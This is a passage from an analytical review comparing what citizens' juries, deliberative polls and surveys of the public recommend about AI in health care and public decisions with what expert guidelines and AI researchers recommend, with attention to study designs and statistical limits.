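If regulators followed the Australian jury and approved only AI systems at least as good as current practice, patients who refused AI would on average get diagnoses no more accurate than those made with it, and possibly less accurate. Patients could still reasonably prefer care without AI, but hospitals would have to keep enough trained staff to offer it. The words "where feasible" do not specify how much hospitals should spend on this.

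The Irish jurors' reported requests about explanation mainly concerned telling patients that AI is in use. The jurors accepted automatic enrolment of patients' data for training AI, provided that the health service informed people clearly and let them opt out.

The jury's recommendations were most detailed about accountability. According to the Irish Times, the jury proposed a statutory regulator that would license systems, set and enforce standards, publish compliance reports and impose penalties. A separate commissioner would handle complaints from the public. The jury also wanted contingency plans for when systems fail.

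Jurors voted on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. Saintraint explains that a recommendation passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three. With all 24 voting, it needed 20 jurors, so it could go into the report even if four rejected it. It could also pass without anyone liking it. Some disagreement remained, since the process included a minority report, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). The company's education adviser sat on the jury.

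### The Brussels jury

The Brussels jury considered an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a brownout, when there is too little power for every household. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) asked residents what principles should guide such a system and what it must never do. About 100 people responded to online and street campaigns, and the organisers selected 20 of them to reflect the city's population. Only 14 came to the first of three eight-hour sessions, 12 to the second and 9 to the third.

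In the interview *Ana Pop Stefanija* (Rogliano and Pop Stefanija), Pop Stefanija says the jurors identified 29 types of household and chose five as priorities, then did the same with 30 values. Their final list has seven principles. The system must meet everyone's primary needs, redistribute power in favour of the disadvantaged, and not cut anyone off without first verifying the situation. It must exclude data that could lead to discrimination and collect as little data as possible. Its algorithms must be open to audit and described in ordinary language, and it must take users' objections into account.

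The jurors therefore asked for an explanation of the system and a way to contest its decisions. They did not specify who should validate a disconnection, so a second computer program might satisfy that principle. Households also have no option like a patient's refusal of AI, because they can't easily leave a shared electricity supply. Pop Stefanija and Heyman report no votes on the principles, and the facilitators worked towards consensus, so it is unclear how strongly the nine remaining jurors agreed.

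The principles also conflict. To favour disadvantaged households, the system would need to know who is poor, ill or dependent on medical equipment, which is the kind of personal data it is supposed to collect sparingly. In one exercise, the jurors had to choose which of two fictional households should get power. They found the choice hard and emotional, and appealed to solidarity, vulnerability and equity. The list they wrote reflects only some of that difficulty.

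Pop Stefanija and Heyman acknowledge another limit. Because the project was about AI, they had told facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all. One juror complained afterwards that this was the main bias in the process. The Australian jurors could reject the technology, because their question included the words "if any", but they accepted it with conditions.

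They also concede that the jury's list looks like the abstract principles experts usually write, which the project had hoped to improve on. The jurors asked what data the system would use and how it would decide, but nobody could tell them because no system existed. Without those details, they could do little more than name values, and most people, expert or not, would name fairness, privacy and transparency.

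Two earlier British groups also considered automated decisions outside health care. The RSA ran a jury of 29 people in 2018, and the 50 members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council met for 60 hours over nine months in 2020 to discuss technologies such as facial recognition. Carter and colleagues note that both groups called for independent evaluation, clear responsibility and some form of consent, much as the Australian jury did.

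### What expert bodies recommended

*FUTURE-AI* (2025) is an international guideline for trustworthy AI in health care. A consortium of 117 experts in 50 countries, including AI scientists, clinical researchers, ethicists and social scientists, developed it over two years through a literature review, a modified Delphi survey and online meetings. It lists thirty practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

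Two publications for medical imaging professionals describe some of the practices. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, lists quality control of a system's inputs and outputs, regular audits for drift in its performance, and a log of its predictions and the clinical decisions made with them. It also mentions training suited to different users and calibrated information about uncertainty. A system is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for assessing AI in radiology, adds that developers should define the system's intended use and allow for differences between hospitals in patients, equipment and computer systems.

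Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which sets standards for health and social care, has published national guidance on the same subject as the Irish jury. The *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on which HIQA consulted in January 2026, calls accountability the foundation for using AI safely. The draft also required a process with built-in human oversight, according to the press report *Human oversight crucial in how AI is used in healthcare*. O'Shea (2026) reported in *HIQA publishes first national guidance on AI in healthcare* that the final version came out on 30 July. It has four principles: accountability, a human rights-based approach, safety and wellbeing, and responsiveness.

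HIQA interviewed experts for its guidance, but it also held two public consultations and ran focus groups, and it credits members of the public with helping to shape the text. If the guidance resembles the jury's recommendations, that may be because laypeople contributed to both.

The table compares the two health juries with these documents. The Brussels jury is left out because its subject was electricity.

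| | Request | Juries | Expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Checks on systems in use | Australia: continual evaluation, compulsory monitoring and reporting | *FUTURE-AI*: quality control and regular audits |
| Both | Staff training | Australia: before clinical use; Ireland: a priority for the workforce | *FUTURE-AI*: training suited to different users |
| Both | A stated purpose | Australia: developers tell the regulator the purpose and known flaws | *FUTURE-AI*: developers define the intended use |
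| Both | Fairness | Australia: representative training data; Ireland: equitable access | *FUTURE-AI*: one of six principles |
| Both | Human oversight | Ireland: AI works alongside humans | HIQA: oversight built into the process |
| Both | Accountability | Australia: direction from professional bodies; Ireland: penalties for breaches | HIQA: clear lines of accountability within services |
| Juries, not *FUTURE-AI* | New public bodies | Australia: a charter and independent board; Ireland: a regulator and a commissioner | |
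| Juries, not *FUTURE-AI* | Refusing AI | Australia: patients may decline it; Ireland: care without AI where feasible | |
| Juries, not *FUTURE-AI* | A right to AI | Australia: universal access | |
| Juries, not *FUTURE-AI* | Public ownership | Australia: open-source software that the public owns | |
| *FUTURE-AI*, not the Australian jury | Explainability | | One of six principles |
| *FUTURE-AI*, not the Australian jury | Stated uncertainty | | Calibrated confidence for each result |
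| *FUTURE-AI*, not the Australian jury | Records of use | | A log of predictions and clinical decisions |

### What the matches and gaps can tell us

The juries and the experts largely agree on how to test and supervise a system. Where their lists differ, the jurors' extra requests are mostly about institutions and patients' rights, and the experts' are about the design of the tool. But the two groups were answering different questions. The juries advised governments, which can set up a regulator, whereas *FUTURE-AI* is for people who develop and deploy tools, who can't set one up. The differences therefore don't necessarily show that the public cares about power and experts care about engineering.

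When professionals address governments, their recommendations can resemble the jurors'. Carter and colleagues cite the Australian Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, which called for national regulation of AI in health care in May 2023, a few weeks after the jury finished. In Ireland, the health service's chief clinical information officer, Richard Greene, welcomed the jury's emphasis on people and told The Irish Times that AI is an aid to professionals, not a replacement. Greene had sat on the jury's oversight panel, so his opinion is not independent, but it doesn't suggest that professionals and jurors disagree about human involvement.

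The experts' extra items are equally weak evidence of disagreement. Australian jurors discussed uncertainty and listed a system's failure to communicate its decisions as probabilities as a harm, but they didn't make a recommendation about it. They had only a weekend to draft, and a layperson who wants "monitoring" may well want logs without thinking to ask for them.

A threshold can also make two groups look further apart than they are. Suppose that a jury of 24 and an expert panel both require 80% support to list an item. If 19 jurors (79%) and 82% of the experts support an item, it appears only on the experts' list, though one more juror's vote would put it on both. An item that 70% of each group supported would appear on neither list.

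The Australian list does not include individual explanations, which fits van der Veer and colleagues' suggestion that the public may value explainability in health care less than professionals often assume. This support is weak because nobody asked the jurors to choose between explanations and anything else. They may have assumed that a doctor would explain the diagnosis, as the British jurors did in the kidney case.

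Jurors and experts are more likely to disagree about public ownership. Jurors wanted to avoid monopolies and keep financial motives out of health software. Developers who sell such software have an obvious reason to object, and some professionals at the British roundtables worried about trade secrets even when they were only discussing how to explain AI decisions. But this would be a dispute between the public and companies, and an academic ethicist might side with the jurors.

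Jurors and experts may also differ on the right to refuse AI. This right matters more to patients than to the people who build the tools, and it makes a hospital harder to run. HIQA's human rights-based approach suggests that a regulator may be closer to the jurors on this point than a consortium writing for developers is.

Some of the jurors' requests also overlap with existing rules. HIQA explains that AI software classed as a medical device already needs certification before it goes on the EU market, usually by an independent body if the risk is high. In Australia, the medicines and devices regulator already examines some of what the jury wanted, such as training data. Experts who know this might leave such items off a list of new proposals even if they fully support them.

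Ireland has since done some of what its jury wanted, though it is hard to tell whether the jury influenced these decisions. Jurors asked for a national strategy by 2026, and the health authorities have published one called AI for Care. A bill to support a national AI office passed the upper house of parliament on 15 July 2026. According to HIQA, the bill is meant to apply the EU's AI Act without adding national requirements. A separate health regulator with its own licences and penalties would add such requirements.

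### Experts in the jury room

Experts also helped form the jurors' opinions. All four speakers at the Australian jury co-authored the article that reported its results. One was an epidemiologist who specialises in evaluating medical tests, and the jury later recommended independent peer assessment, realistic trials and transparent reporting. The notes behind another recommendation refer to systems that can detect strokes in large blood vessels but not in small ones, a limitation few laypeople would have known about beforehand.

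The same people sometimes work on both citizens' juries and expert guidance. Yves Saint James Aquino, who helped facilitate the Australian jury, also co-authored *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) with Starke, Gille and colleagues, which gives the recommendations of an international expert panel. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, whose members interpret scans that AI may one day read, arranged to make an opening statement to the jury in Sydney. Observers from several organisations attended under a protocol that limited their influence.

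The experts did not necessarily dictate the result. The speakers reviewed one another's talks, one covered benefits and another harms, and jurors chose their own topics and wording. A jury also needs to learn the facts from someone. But if jurors and experts both recommend audits, the jurors may have reached the idea independently or accepted it from a speaker they trusted. A questionnaire before the first talk would have helped to show which happened.

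The organisers of the Brussels jury later questioned their choice of witnesses, a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that logistics and their own assumptions about expertise kept out people from local energy-sharing groups, who could have described how neighbours divide up energy in practice. Hearing only academics is likely to bring a jury's recommendations closer to academics' own views.

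No expert panel worked through the same question and case studies as either health jury. The Australian researchers interviewed experts from several disciplines, but for a separate study on the narrower subject of algorithmic bias.

### A direct comparison outside AI

An Australian jury on dementia came closer, because it judged a specific practice that professional guidelines also covered (Thomas et al., 2019, *An Australian community jury to consider case-finding for dementia*). The practice was case-finding, in which a family doctor starts testing for dementia in a patient who has not noticed any symptoms. Ten people aged 50 to 70 from the Gold Coast spent two days hearing experts on dementia, the benefits and harms of testing, and the ethics. They then voted on whether the health system should encourage doctors to use case-finding for people over 50.

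All ten voted against it. They cited the lack of effective treatments, the harm a diagnosis could do and the possibility that doctors had a financial incentive to test. Knowing that some doctors tested anyway, they also proposed changes to the guidelines. Thomas and colleagues concluded that informed citizens' preferences differed from general practice guidelines, and that doctors who offer such tests should make the decision with the patient.

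This is stronger evidence of disagreement than a difference between two lists, because the jurors had to accept or reject something that doctors were already doing. Thomas and colleagues also questioned the jurors before and after the jury. By the end, the jurors knew more about dementia, were less favourable to case-finding and were less inclined to take a test themselves. Their intentions about taking a test varied more than their votes, so some may have opposed the policy but still wanted the option of a test.

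The jury had only ten members and no control group, and the guideline authors did not vote on the same question after the same two-day process. Some of the disagreement may also have been about facts. If a treatment could stop dementia early, the jurors' first objection would disappear, and they might agree with doctors who favour testing. Their concern about financial incentives would remain, and doctors may be less likely to raise it about themselves.

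## Deliberative polls with control groups

Several Deliberative Polls on AI had control groups, unlike the dementia jury, so researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway.

Comparison with a control group works only if the deliberators and the controls would have changed by the same amount without deliberation. This is more plausible when most people in both groups stay to the end. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll on AI chatbots that Meta ran with Stanford University in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in October 2023. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate did so, whereas 74% of the controls completed the second questionnaire. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may already have been growing keener on them, and a control group can't correct for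 that.

Everyone who deliberates in these polls is a layperson, so the polls can fill in the public's row of the two-by-two design, before and after deliberation, but not the experts' row.

### The Norwegian experiment

In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked Norwegians about three decisions that officials were still making without AI. The welfare administration, NAV, chooses which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. A model could help by predicting how long each person will be away. The integration directorate decides which municipality a refugee settles in. Case managers' assessments determine who gets parole. Some other countries use models that predict reoffending, and Arnesen explains in *Enhancing public sector AI* that these have proved controversial.

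The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population register and recruited 207 of them, among whom graduates were over-represented. At two online events, in June and September 2022, 118 people discussed AI and the other 89, the controls, discussed carbon capture and storage. Everyone received briefing materials on their own topic beforehand. An automated moderator took small groups through policy proposals, each group voted on which two questions to ask the experts, and a researcher put the most popular ones to the panel. The groups then repeated this with new discussion points. After five hours, everyone answered the original questionnaire again.

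Having the control group discuss another topic, carbon capture, is a stricter test than leaving them at home. If a day of polite conversation with strangers makes people more open to new ideas in general, it should do so in both groups. But the comparison can't rule out the possibility that people who spent the day on AI sensed that the organisers hoped they would like it.

The questionnaire measured support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as the neutral point.

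| Use of AI | Deliberators before | Deliberators after | Controls before | Controls after | Gain over controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 0.88 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.97 |

The averages come from the article's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). The last column is the deliberators' change minus the controls' change, calculated before rounding. For parole, the deliberators' average support rose by 0.90 points, from mild opposition to mild support, while the controls' fell by 0.07, so the gain is 0.97.

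In the sick-leave figures, the deliberators were 1.11 points more supportive than the controls after the event, but they had already been 0.32 points more supportive before it. Only the remaining 0.80 points can be an effect of deliberation.

The control group's answers hardly changed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have given almost the same result. That might not have been true of a later poll. The events took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and Norwegians rated their own knowledge of AI more highly in 2023 than in 2021. If ChatGPT had been released between the two questionnaires, both groups might have changed their minds because of it.

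The supplement also contains a regression that omits some answers and gives slightly larger gains of 1.00 points for parole, 0.94 for refugees and 0.85 for sick leave. These figures correct the regression's labels for refugees and parole, which appear to be swapped because the controls' starting level in the column headed "refugee" is 3.53, matching parole in the table of averages. The 95% confidence interval for the parole gain is about 0.4 to 1.6 points. All three gains are clearly above zero, but the sample is too small to show whether opinion moved more on parole than on the other two issues.

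Parole remained the least popular use, 0.70 points behind refugee settlement before deliberation and 0.74 behind afterwards. Support for all three uses rose by similar amounts, which looks more like a general warming to AI in government than a result of learning what AI could do in each job, since the gains might then have differed. However, the same arguments, such as speed or consistency, may have applied to all three.

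The deliberators also felt better informed. On a five-point scale, their ratings of their own knowledge rose by 0.38 points more than the controls' for AI, 0.52 for how Norway settles refugees and 0.48 for how NAV picks people for meetings. So they thought they had learned at least as much about the existing procedures as about the technology. That might explain some of the support, if learning how officials decide now made the alternative look better. But the researchers didn't test what people knew, and the experiment didn't vary knowledge separately from the rest of the event, so it can't show that knowledge caused the change.

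The questions asked whether the authorities should be open to using AI "when deciding" each matter. They did not specify whether a person would make or check the decision, how accurate the system would be or whether it would give reasons. A Norwegian who moved from 3 to 5 on parole may have pictured a tool that advises a case manager and explains its advice. That person could still agree with the 28 British jurors who gave up accuracy for at least a partial explanation in the criminal justice scenario. Participants completed the final questionnaire at the end of the same day, so the experiment does not show how long the change lasted.

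### A poll on the Colorado law

A US poll covered the conditions that the Norwegian questions left out. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* put proposals from Colorado's 2024 AI law to 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The law was about systems that predict and decide, not ones that generate text or images. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use such systems.

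The Colorado groups were big enough to detect a large change of opinion, but could easily miss a moderate one. If about half of each group supported a proposal, the gap between the deliberators and the controls after the event would have to exceed about 18 percentage points to fall outside the usual 95% margin of error. The threshold for the national groups is about 9 points.

The law the participants discussed never took effect. In the same month, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, convened a working group to settle disagreements about it. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that the group met behind closed doors, often with business and technology groups on one side and civil rights and labour groups on the other, and agreed unanimously on a new framework. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright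 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

A random sample of the public and a group of well-informed insiders considered the same law at about the same time. But the insiders represented organisations with something to gain or lose, and they reached unanimity by negotiating, so comparing the two groups is not the same as comparing public and expert judgement. Computer scientists or lawyers with no client to represent might have agreed on something different.

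The new law drops several duties for companies, including the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It keeps some rights for individuals and preserves, in some form, what state senator Robert Rodriguez had told reporters were his core values: letting consumers know they have access to the decision and giving them a chance to correct it (Birkeland, *AI policy group makes recommendations*, 2026).

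葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, sets out the main duties. Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about each system's purpose, known limits and categories of training data. A company that turns someone down must, within 30 days, describe the decision in plain language and state the system's role. It must also tell the person how to ask for more information or a meaningful human review.

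Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the law covers systems that "make, guide or assist" a decision if their output has more than a trivial influence on it. Unlike most of the British and European duties, it therefore covers many decisions that a human formally makes. However, the right to correct personal data applies only to facts, not to scores or predictions. A rejected tenant could have a wrong income figure changed but could not use this right to dispute a risk score. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, an analysis by the privacy group EPIC, the right to human review applies only in some cases, many industries are exempt, and individuals can't sue.

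The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the AI company x.AI had a legal challenge pending when Polis signed it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to delay the duties under its detailed rules until at least twelve months after it publishes the final rules.

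### Approval as a condition

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a November 2025 poll in which 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Meta, Microsoft and other companies helped organise the forum. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user to approve an action before it becomes final.

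This is a form of human involvement in which the person affected by a decision checks it. A customer can see whether a payment is the one they wanted. A case manager who approves a parole recommendation can't easily tell whether the prediction behind it is right, and the prisoner doesn't get to approve it. Someone could want the final say over their own agent and be content for a public authority to use a system with no human check, or the reverse.

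Approval also takes time, so an agent that asks before booking each of a hundred deliveries saves its user less work, and by the fiftieth request the user may be approving without reading. The participants' condition would be more informative if they had chosen between, for example, an agent that asks every time and one that asks only above a certain sum.

The Meta forum of 2023 presented its 38 proposals with arguments for and against, so that participants had to consider trade-offs. They considered, for example, whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise answers, and whether chatbots should be predictable or original. These choices involve privacy, usefulness and offence. None is a choice between accuracy and explanation in a decision about a person, so the forum is better evidence of how deliberation changes opinions of AI than of how people weigh that trade-off.

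The demand for approval suggests that average support in the Norwegian result could have risen because people came to assume there would be safeguards, rather than because they stopped caring about them. Researchers could test this by asking about two versions of parole, one in which an official must approve each recommendation and one in which the system decides alone. If deliberation raised support only for the first version, the increase would depend on an official's approval.

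### Towards experts, or towards AI

In at least one of the Norwegian cases, the settling of refugees, public administrators already supported using AI more than citizens did, according to surveys reported in fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page from the same research project. The deliberators therefore moved toward the administrators' view, but they would have done so even if the event had just made them enthusiastic about AI. Testing whether deliberation brings people closer to experts or only makes them more enthusiastic requires a question on which experts are more critical than the public.

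Experts and the public may differ on bias, since the professionals at the British roundtables were concerned about it in more kinds of system than the jurors were. In the Meta forum, agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, by 3.9 in Germany and by 2.9 in Brazil. Over the same period, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in every country, including from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain.

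So participants became more aware of a fault in the technology and more positive about it overall. This looks more like learning than being won over, since enthusiasm alone would have made them play down the fault. The evidence is limited because these are simple before-and-after changes from a period when AI was constantly in the news, and because chatbot bias is not the same as bias in a system that selects offenders.

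Chang and colleagues also compared people who had used chatbots with people who had not. Non-users were generally more cautious, and the gaps between the two groups usually narrowed after deliberation. Both groups moved towards each other, whereas only the non-users should have moved if deliberation simply brought beginners up to the level of experienced users. Having used a chatbot falls far short of expertise, but the result suggests that better-informed people can also change their minds in these discussions.

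The same might be true of the Norwegian administrators, who answered a survey without deliberating. The results don't show whether the same five hours would have raised their support too or made them more doubtful.

The dementia jury showed that deliberation doesn't always make people keener on a new practice or bring their views closer to those of professionals. Early diagnosis was of little benefit without an effective treatment, whereas in the Norwegian decisions AI at least seemed likely to help with work that officials found slow or difficult. Whether people become more or less favourable probably depends on how good the proposal looks once they know more about it, and on whether the organisers have chosen the facts fairly.

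### Briefing, discussion or experience

The Norwegian gain is the combined effect of reading the materials, talking in small groups and listening to experts. To find out which of these produced the gain, researchers would need another group that received only the materials. If that group's support for AI in parole also rose by about one point, the discussion would have added little to the average.

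An experiment with chatbots comes close to testing deliberation without discussion among citizens. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans for *DeliberationBench*. Most discussed policy proposals one-to-one with one of six AI models, while a control group talked to the chatbots about travel. Conversations lasted ten minutes on average. The 65 proposals came from four earlier Deliberative Polls, including 34 from the Meta forum.

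Proposals that gained or lost support in the polls tended to move the same way in the chatbot conversations. The control group showed no such association, so merely using a chatbot did not produce it. This suggests that arguments and information can account for much of the direction of the change, even when people don't meet anyone who disagrees with them. The evidence is not conclusive because, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, two processes can move opinion the same way by different routes. A chatbot also responds to what people say, so talking to one isn't the same as reading a booklet.

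The chatbot conversations did not narrow disagreement as the polls did. On a scale of 0 to 10, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink in the conversations. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, though the rise was not clearly different from the control group's. Hearing other people's reasons may therefore affect the spread of a group's opinions more than their average. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* notes that the evidence for this kind of convergence came from face-to-face meetings.

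The results from the Norwegian online event are mixed on whether deliberation brings opinions closer together. On sick leave, where the question concerned an invitation to a meeting, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) fell from 1.47 to 1.13 among the deliberators, a much bigger drop than among the controls. On parole, the deliberators' average answer moved, but the standard deviation fell only slightly, by about the same amount as among the controls.

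*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) separates the effects of private reflection and group discussion by measuring opinions before reflection, after it, and again after the discussion. Before the group met, 30% of participants whom an AI system had guided through their own reasoning changed their rating of a policy, compared with 17% in the control condition. By the end of the group discussion, the overall change was no different between the conditions, so guided reflection had brought the change forward without increasing it. This fits the idea that people respond to the considerations themselves, whether they first encounter them alone or in a group.

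The quality of the arguments people hear in the group also seems to matter. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to participants selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. If this is right, discussion does more than repeat the briefing.

Experience with AI is another possible cause. In the Meta forum, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the questionnaires, so some may have come to like AI more by trying it. People who work with AI every day may have come to like it the same way, in which case part of the difference between experts and the public would come from familiarity rather than knowledge.

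A 2023 field experiment tested whether familiarity with automated decisions has this effect. Researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and told them that either an algorithm or a member of the human resources team had assigned them to a well-paid or a badly paid task. The work was the same in every case. Days later, 1,502 of them answered questions from what looked like a different employer about using algorithms instead of human decision-makers in areas such as parole, food stamps and police patrols.

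Having an algorithm as a boss made no difference to these views, even among workers it had rejected for the better-paid task. Workers did notice the algorithm, since those assigned to it were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work. They may have seen no connection between a job worth a few dollars and public policy, and a longer or more serious experience might have had more effect. Workers also learn little about how an algorithmic boss works, whereas people who use a chatbot can see what it gets right and wrong.

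Information did change their views. Each worker rated eight comments by experts, which were either mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Compared with the workers who read about fashion, those who read positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read negative comments were 8 points less likely. Sceptics also became more favourable to AI after reading the positive comments. Because the direction of the change depended on the text, a shift towards AI in a Deliberative Poll reflects its briefing materials as well as its participants.

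The comments had little effect on Americans' views about parole, but in Norway support for AI in parole decisions rose by almost a point out of seven. The Norwegians' five hours of reading, talking and questioning experts may have shifted opinions that a few short comments couldn't. However, the Norwegians were asked whether the authorities should be open to using AI in parole decisions, while the Americans were asked whether an algorithm should make those decisions instead of a person.

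## Surveys that question both experts and the public

In some surveys, experts and the public answer the same questions without being given anything to read or discuss. These surveys provide the "before deliberation" column of the two-by-two design, so deliberation can't explain any gap between the groups. Expertise may not explain it either, because the groups often also differ in age, sex, politics and employer.

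### Beliefs, weights and stakes

Suppose a bank wants a computer system to decide loan applications. An AI researcher approves and a shop assistant objects. The researcher may expect the system to refuse 50 good applicants in every 1,000, while the shop assistant expects 200. Or they may both expect 50 wrong refusals and an answer in a minute instead of a week, but weigh errors and speed differently. Their personal stakes may also differ, because the researcher has a good salary and is unlikely to be one of the 50.

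As with the stroke systems, a trial could settle the disagreement about beliefs, such as how many errors to expect, but not the one about weights, such as how much those errors matter. A difference in stakes is easily mistaken for either kind of disagreement, because someone with little to lose may expect fewer errors or mind them less.

Researchers can detect different beliefs by asking both groups for forecasts. To detect different weights, they must either measure what each person expects and how strongly it affects their overall judgement, or describe the outcomes so precisely that everyone judges the same ones. To detect the effect of stakes, they need to know something about each person's situation.

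### Ratings of 71 possible developments

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the expectations and overall judgements of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI researchers, most of whom also lived in Germany. The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026.

Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

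The experts rated the developments as more likely (25 vs. 13), less risky (19 vs. 35) and more useful (15 vs. −5) than the public did. Their overall judgement averaged −4, compared with −20 for the public. Both averages are negative partly because the list includes developments such as AI destroying humanity, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either average.

Five of the statements below are about AI making decisions about people or diagnosing them, and the sixth is about explanation.

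| In ten years, AI ... | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Benefit: experts | Benefit: public | Overall: experts | Overall: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 5 | 21 | 54 | 32 | 61 | 16 |
| decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 | 55 | 6 | 39 | −15 |
| administers justice in legal matters | 40 | 65 | 22 | −26 | −12 | −43 |
| decides who gets an important loan | 29 | 42 | 21 | −13 | −17 | −33 |
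| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 56 | 58 | −2 | −30 | −22 | −46 |
| explains its decisions | −51 | 11 | 54 | 16 | 52 | 6 |

The experts were more favourable to all five uses than the public, but the two groups ranked them in nearly the same order. Both liked diagnosis best and personnel decisions least, and both disliked the idea of AI administering justice. Across all 71 statements, the correlation between the groups' overall judgements was 0.86, where 1 would mean the two sets of judgements rose and fell exactly together. The order resembles the British juries' votes, which separated the medical scenarios from recruitment and criminal justice.

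The public's rating fell from 16 for diagnosis to −15 for deciding on treatment, so many people seem willing to let AI diagnose a disease but not choose the treatment. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) found a similar pattern in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, their review of 251 studies. People tend to support AI that seems to add to human abilities, as in diagnosis, and to be more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten rights. The experts' rating also fell for treatment but stayed well above zero, and the 54-point gap between experts and the public on treatment is the widest in the table.

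Only about 25 experts rated each statement. If their answers varied as much as the experts' answers overall, a gap smaller than about 25 points could easily be due to chance. The gap on loans is under that threshold and the gap on personnel decisions is just under it, but the gaps on diagnosis, treatment and explanation are well above it.

Experts gave the statement about AI explaining its decisions an average rating of 52, and the public gave it 6. This resembles the gap that van der Veer and colleagues suggested between healthcare professionals and citizens. But neither the statement nor the physician survey that van der Veer and colleagues cited mentioned a loss of accuracy. The public also rated an AI that explains its decisions as slightly risky. Some people may have been reacting to the idea of AI making decisions at all.

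Half of the public finished the survey in under 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings, and the experts were about as fast. Brauner and colleagues accept that the survey recorded feelings more than careful weighing. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so the wording was not exactly the same. More than half of the experts described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, rather than as experts or recognised authorities.

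### Whether experts give risk less weight

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how each group combines risk and benefit into an overall judgement. They averaged each person's ratings and used regression to find the formula that best predicted overall judgement. On the scale from −100 to +100, the formulas are:

Experts: overall judgement = −10.1 + 0.623 × benefit − 0.195 × risk

Public: overall judgement = −3.6 + 0.703 × benefit − 0.361 × risk

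If two members of the public see equal benefit in AI but one rates its risk 10 points higher, the formula predicts that that person's overall judgement will be 3.6 points lower. For experts, the difference would be about 2 points. Rating the benefit 10 points higher raises the predicted judgement by 7 points for the public and by 6 for experts. Risk therefore counts about half as much as benefit for the public and about a third as much for experts.

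The difference between the two risk coefficients is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. But it doesn't explain why the experts were more favourable on average. If we put the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit into the public's formula, the predicted judgement is about 0, slightly more favourable than the experts' own −4. If we put the public's average ratings into the experts' formula, the prediction is −20, the same as the public's actual average. Each group's ratings give nearly the same result with either formula, so the experts were more favourable because they saw less risk and more benefit.

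This suggests a difference in beliefs, but "useful" and "risky" are partly value judgements. Two people could expect a recruitment system to save a company the same amount of money and still disagree about whether that makes it useful. Some differences in weights may therefore appear as differences in ratings.

Risk and benefit also account for 82% of the variation in the public's judgements but only 55% of the variation in the experts', so the experts' judgements probably depend more on things other than risk and benefit. One may be how likely they think the developments are. Experts who thought the developments more likely tended to judge them more favourably, but there was almost no such relationship among the public.

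The appendix to the study repeats the analysis with the 71 statements as the units instead of the people. This version measures how much worse a group judges a development that it considers riskier than another. Its risk coefficients are nearly equal, at −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public. The benefit coefficients are 0.795 for experts and 0.710 for the public, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

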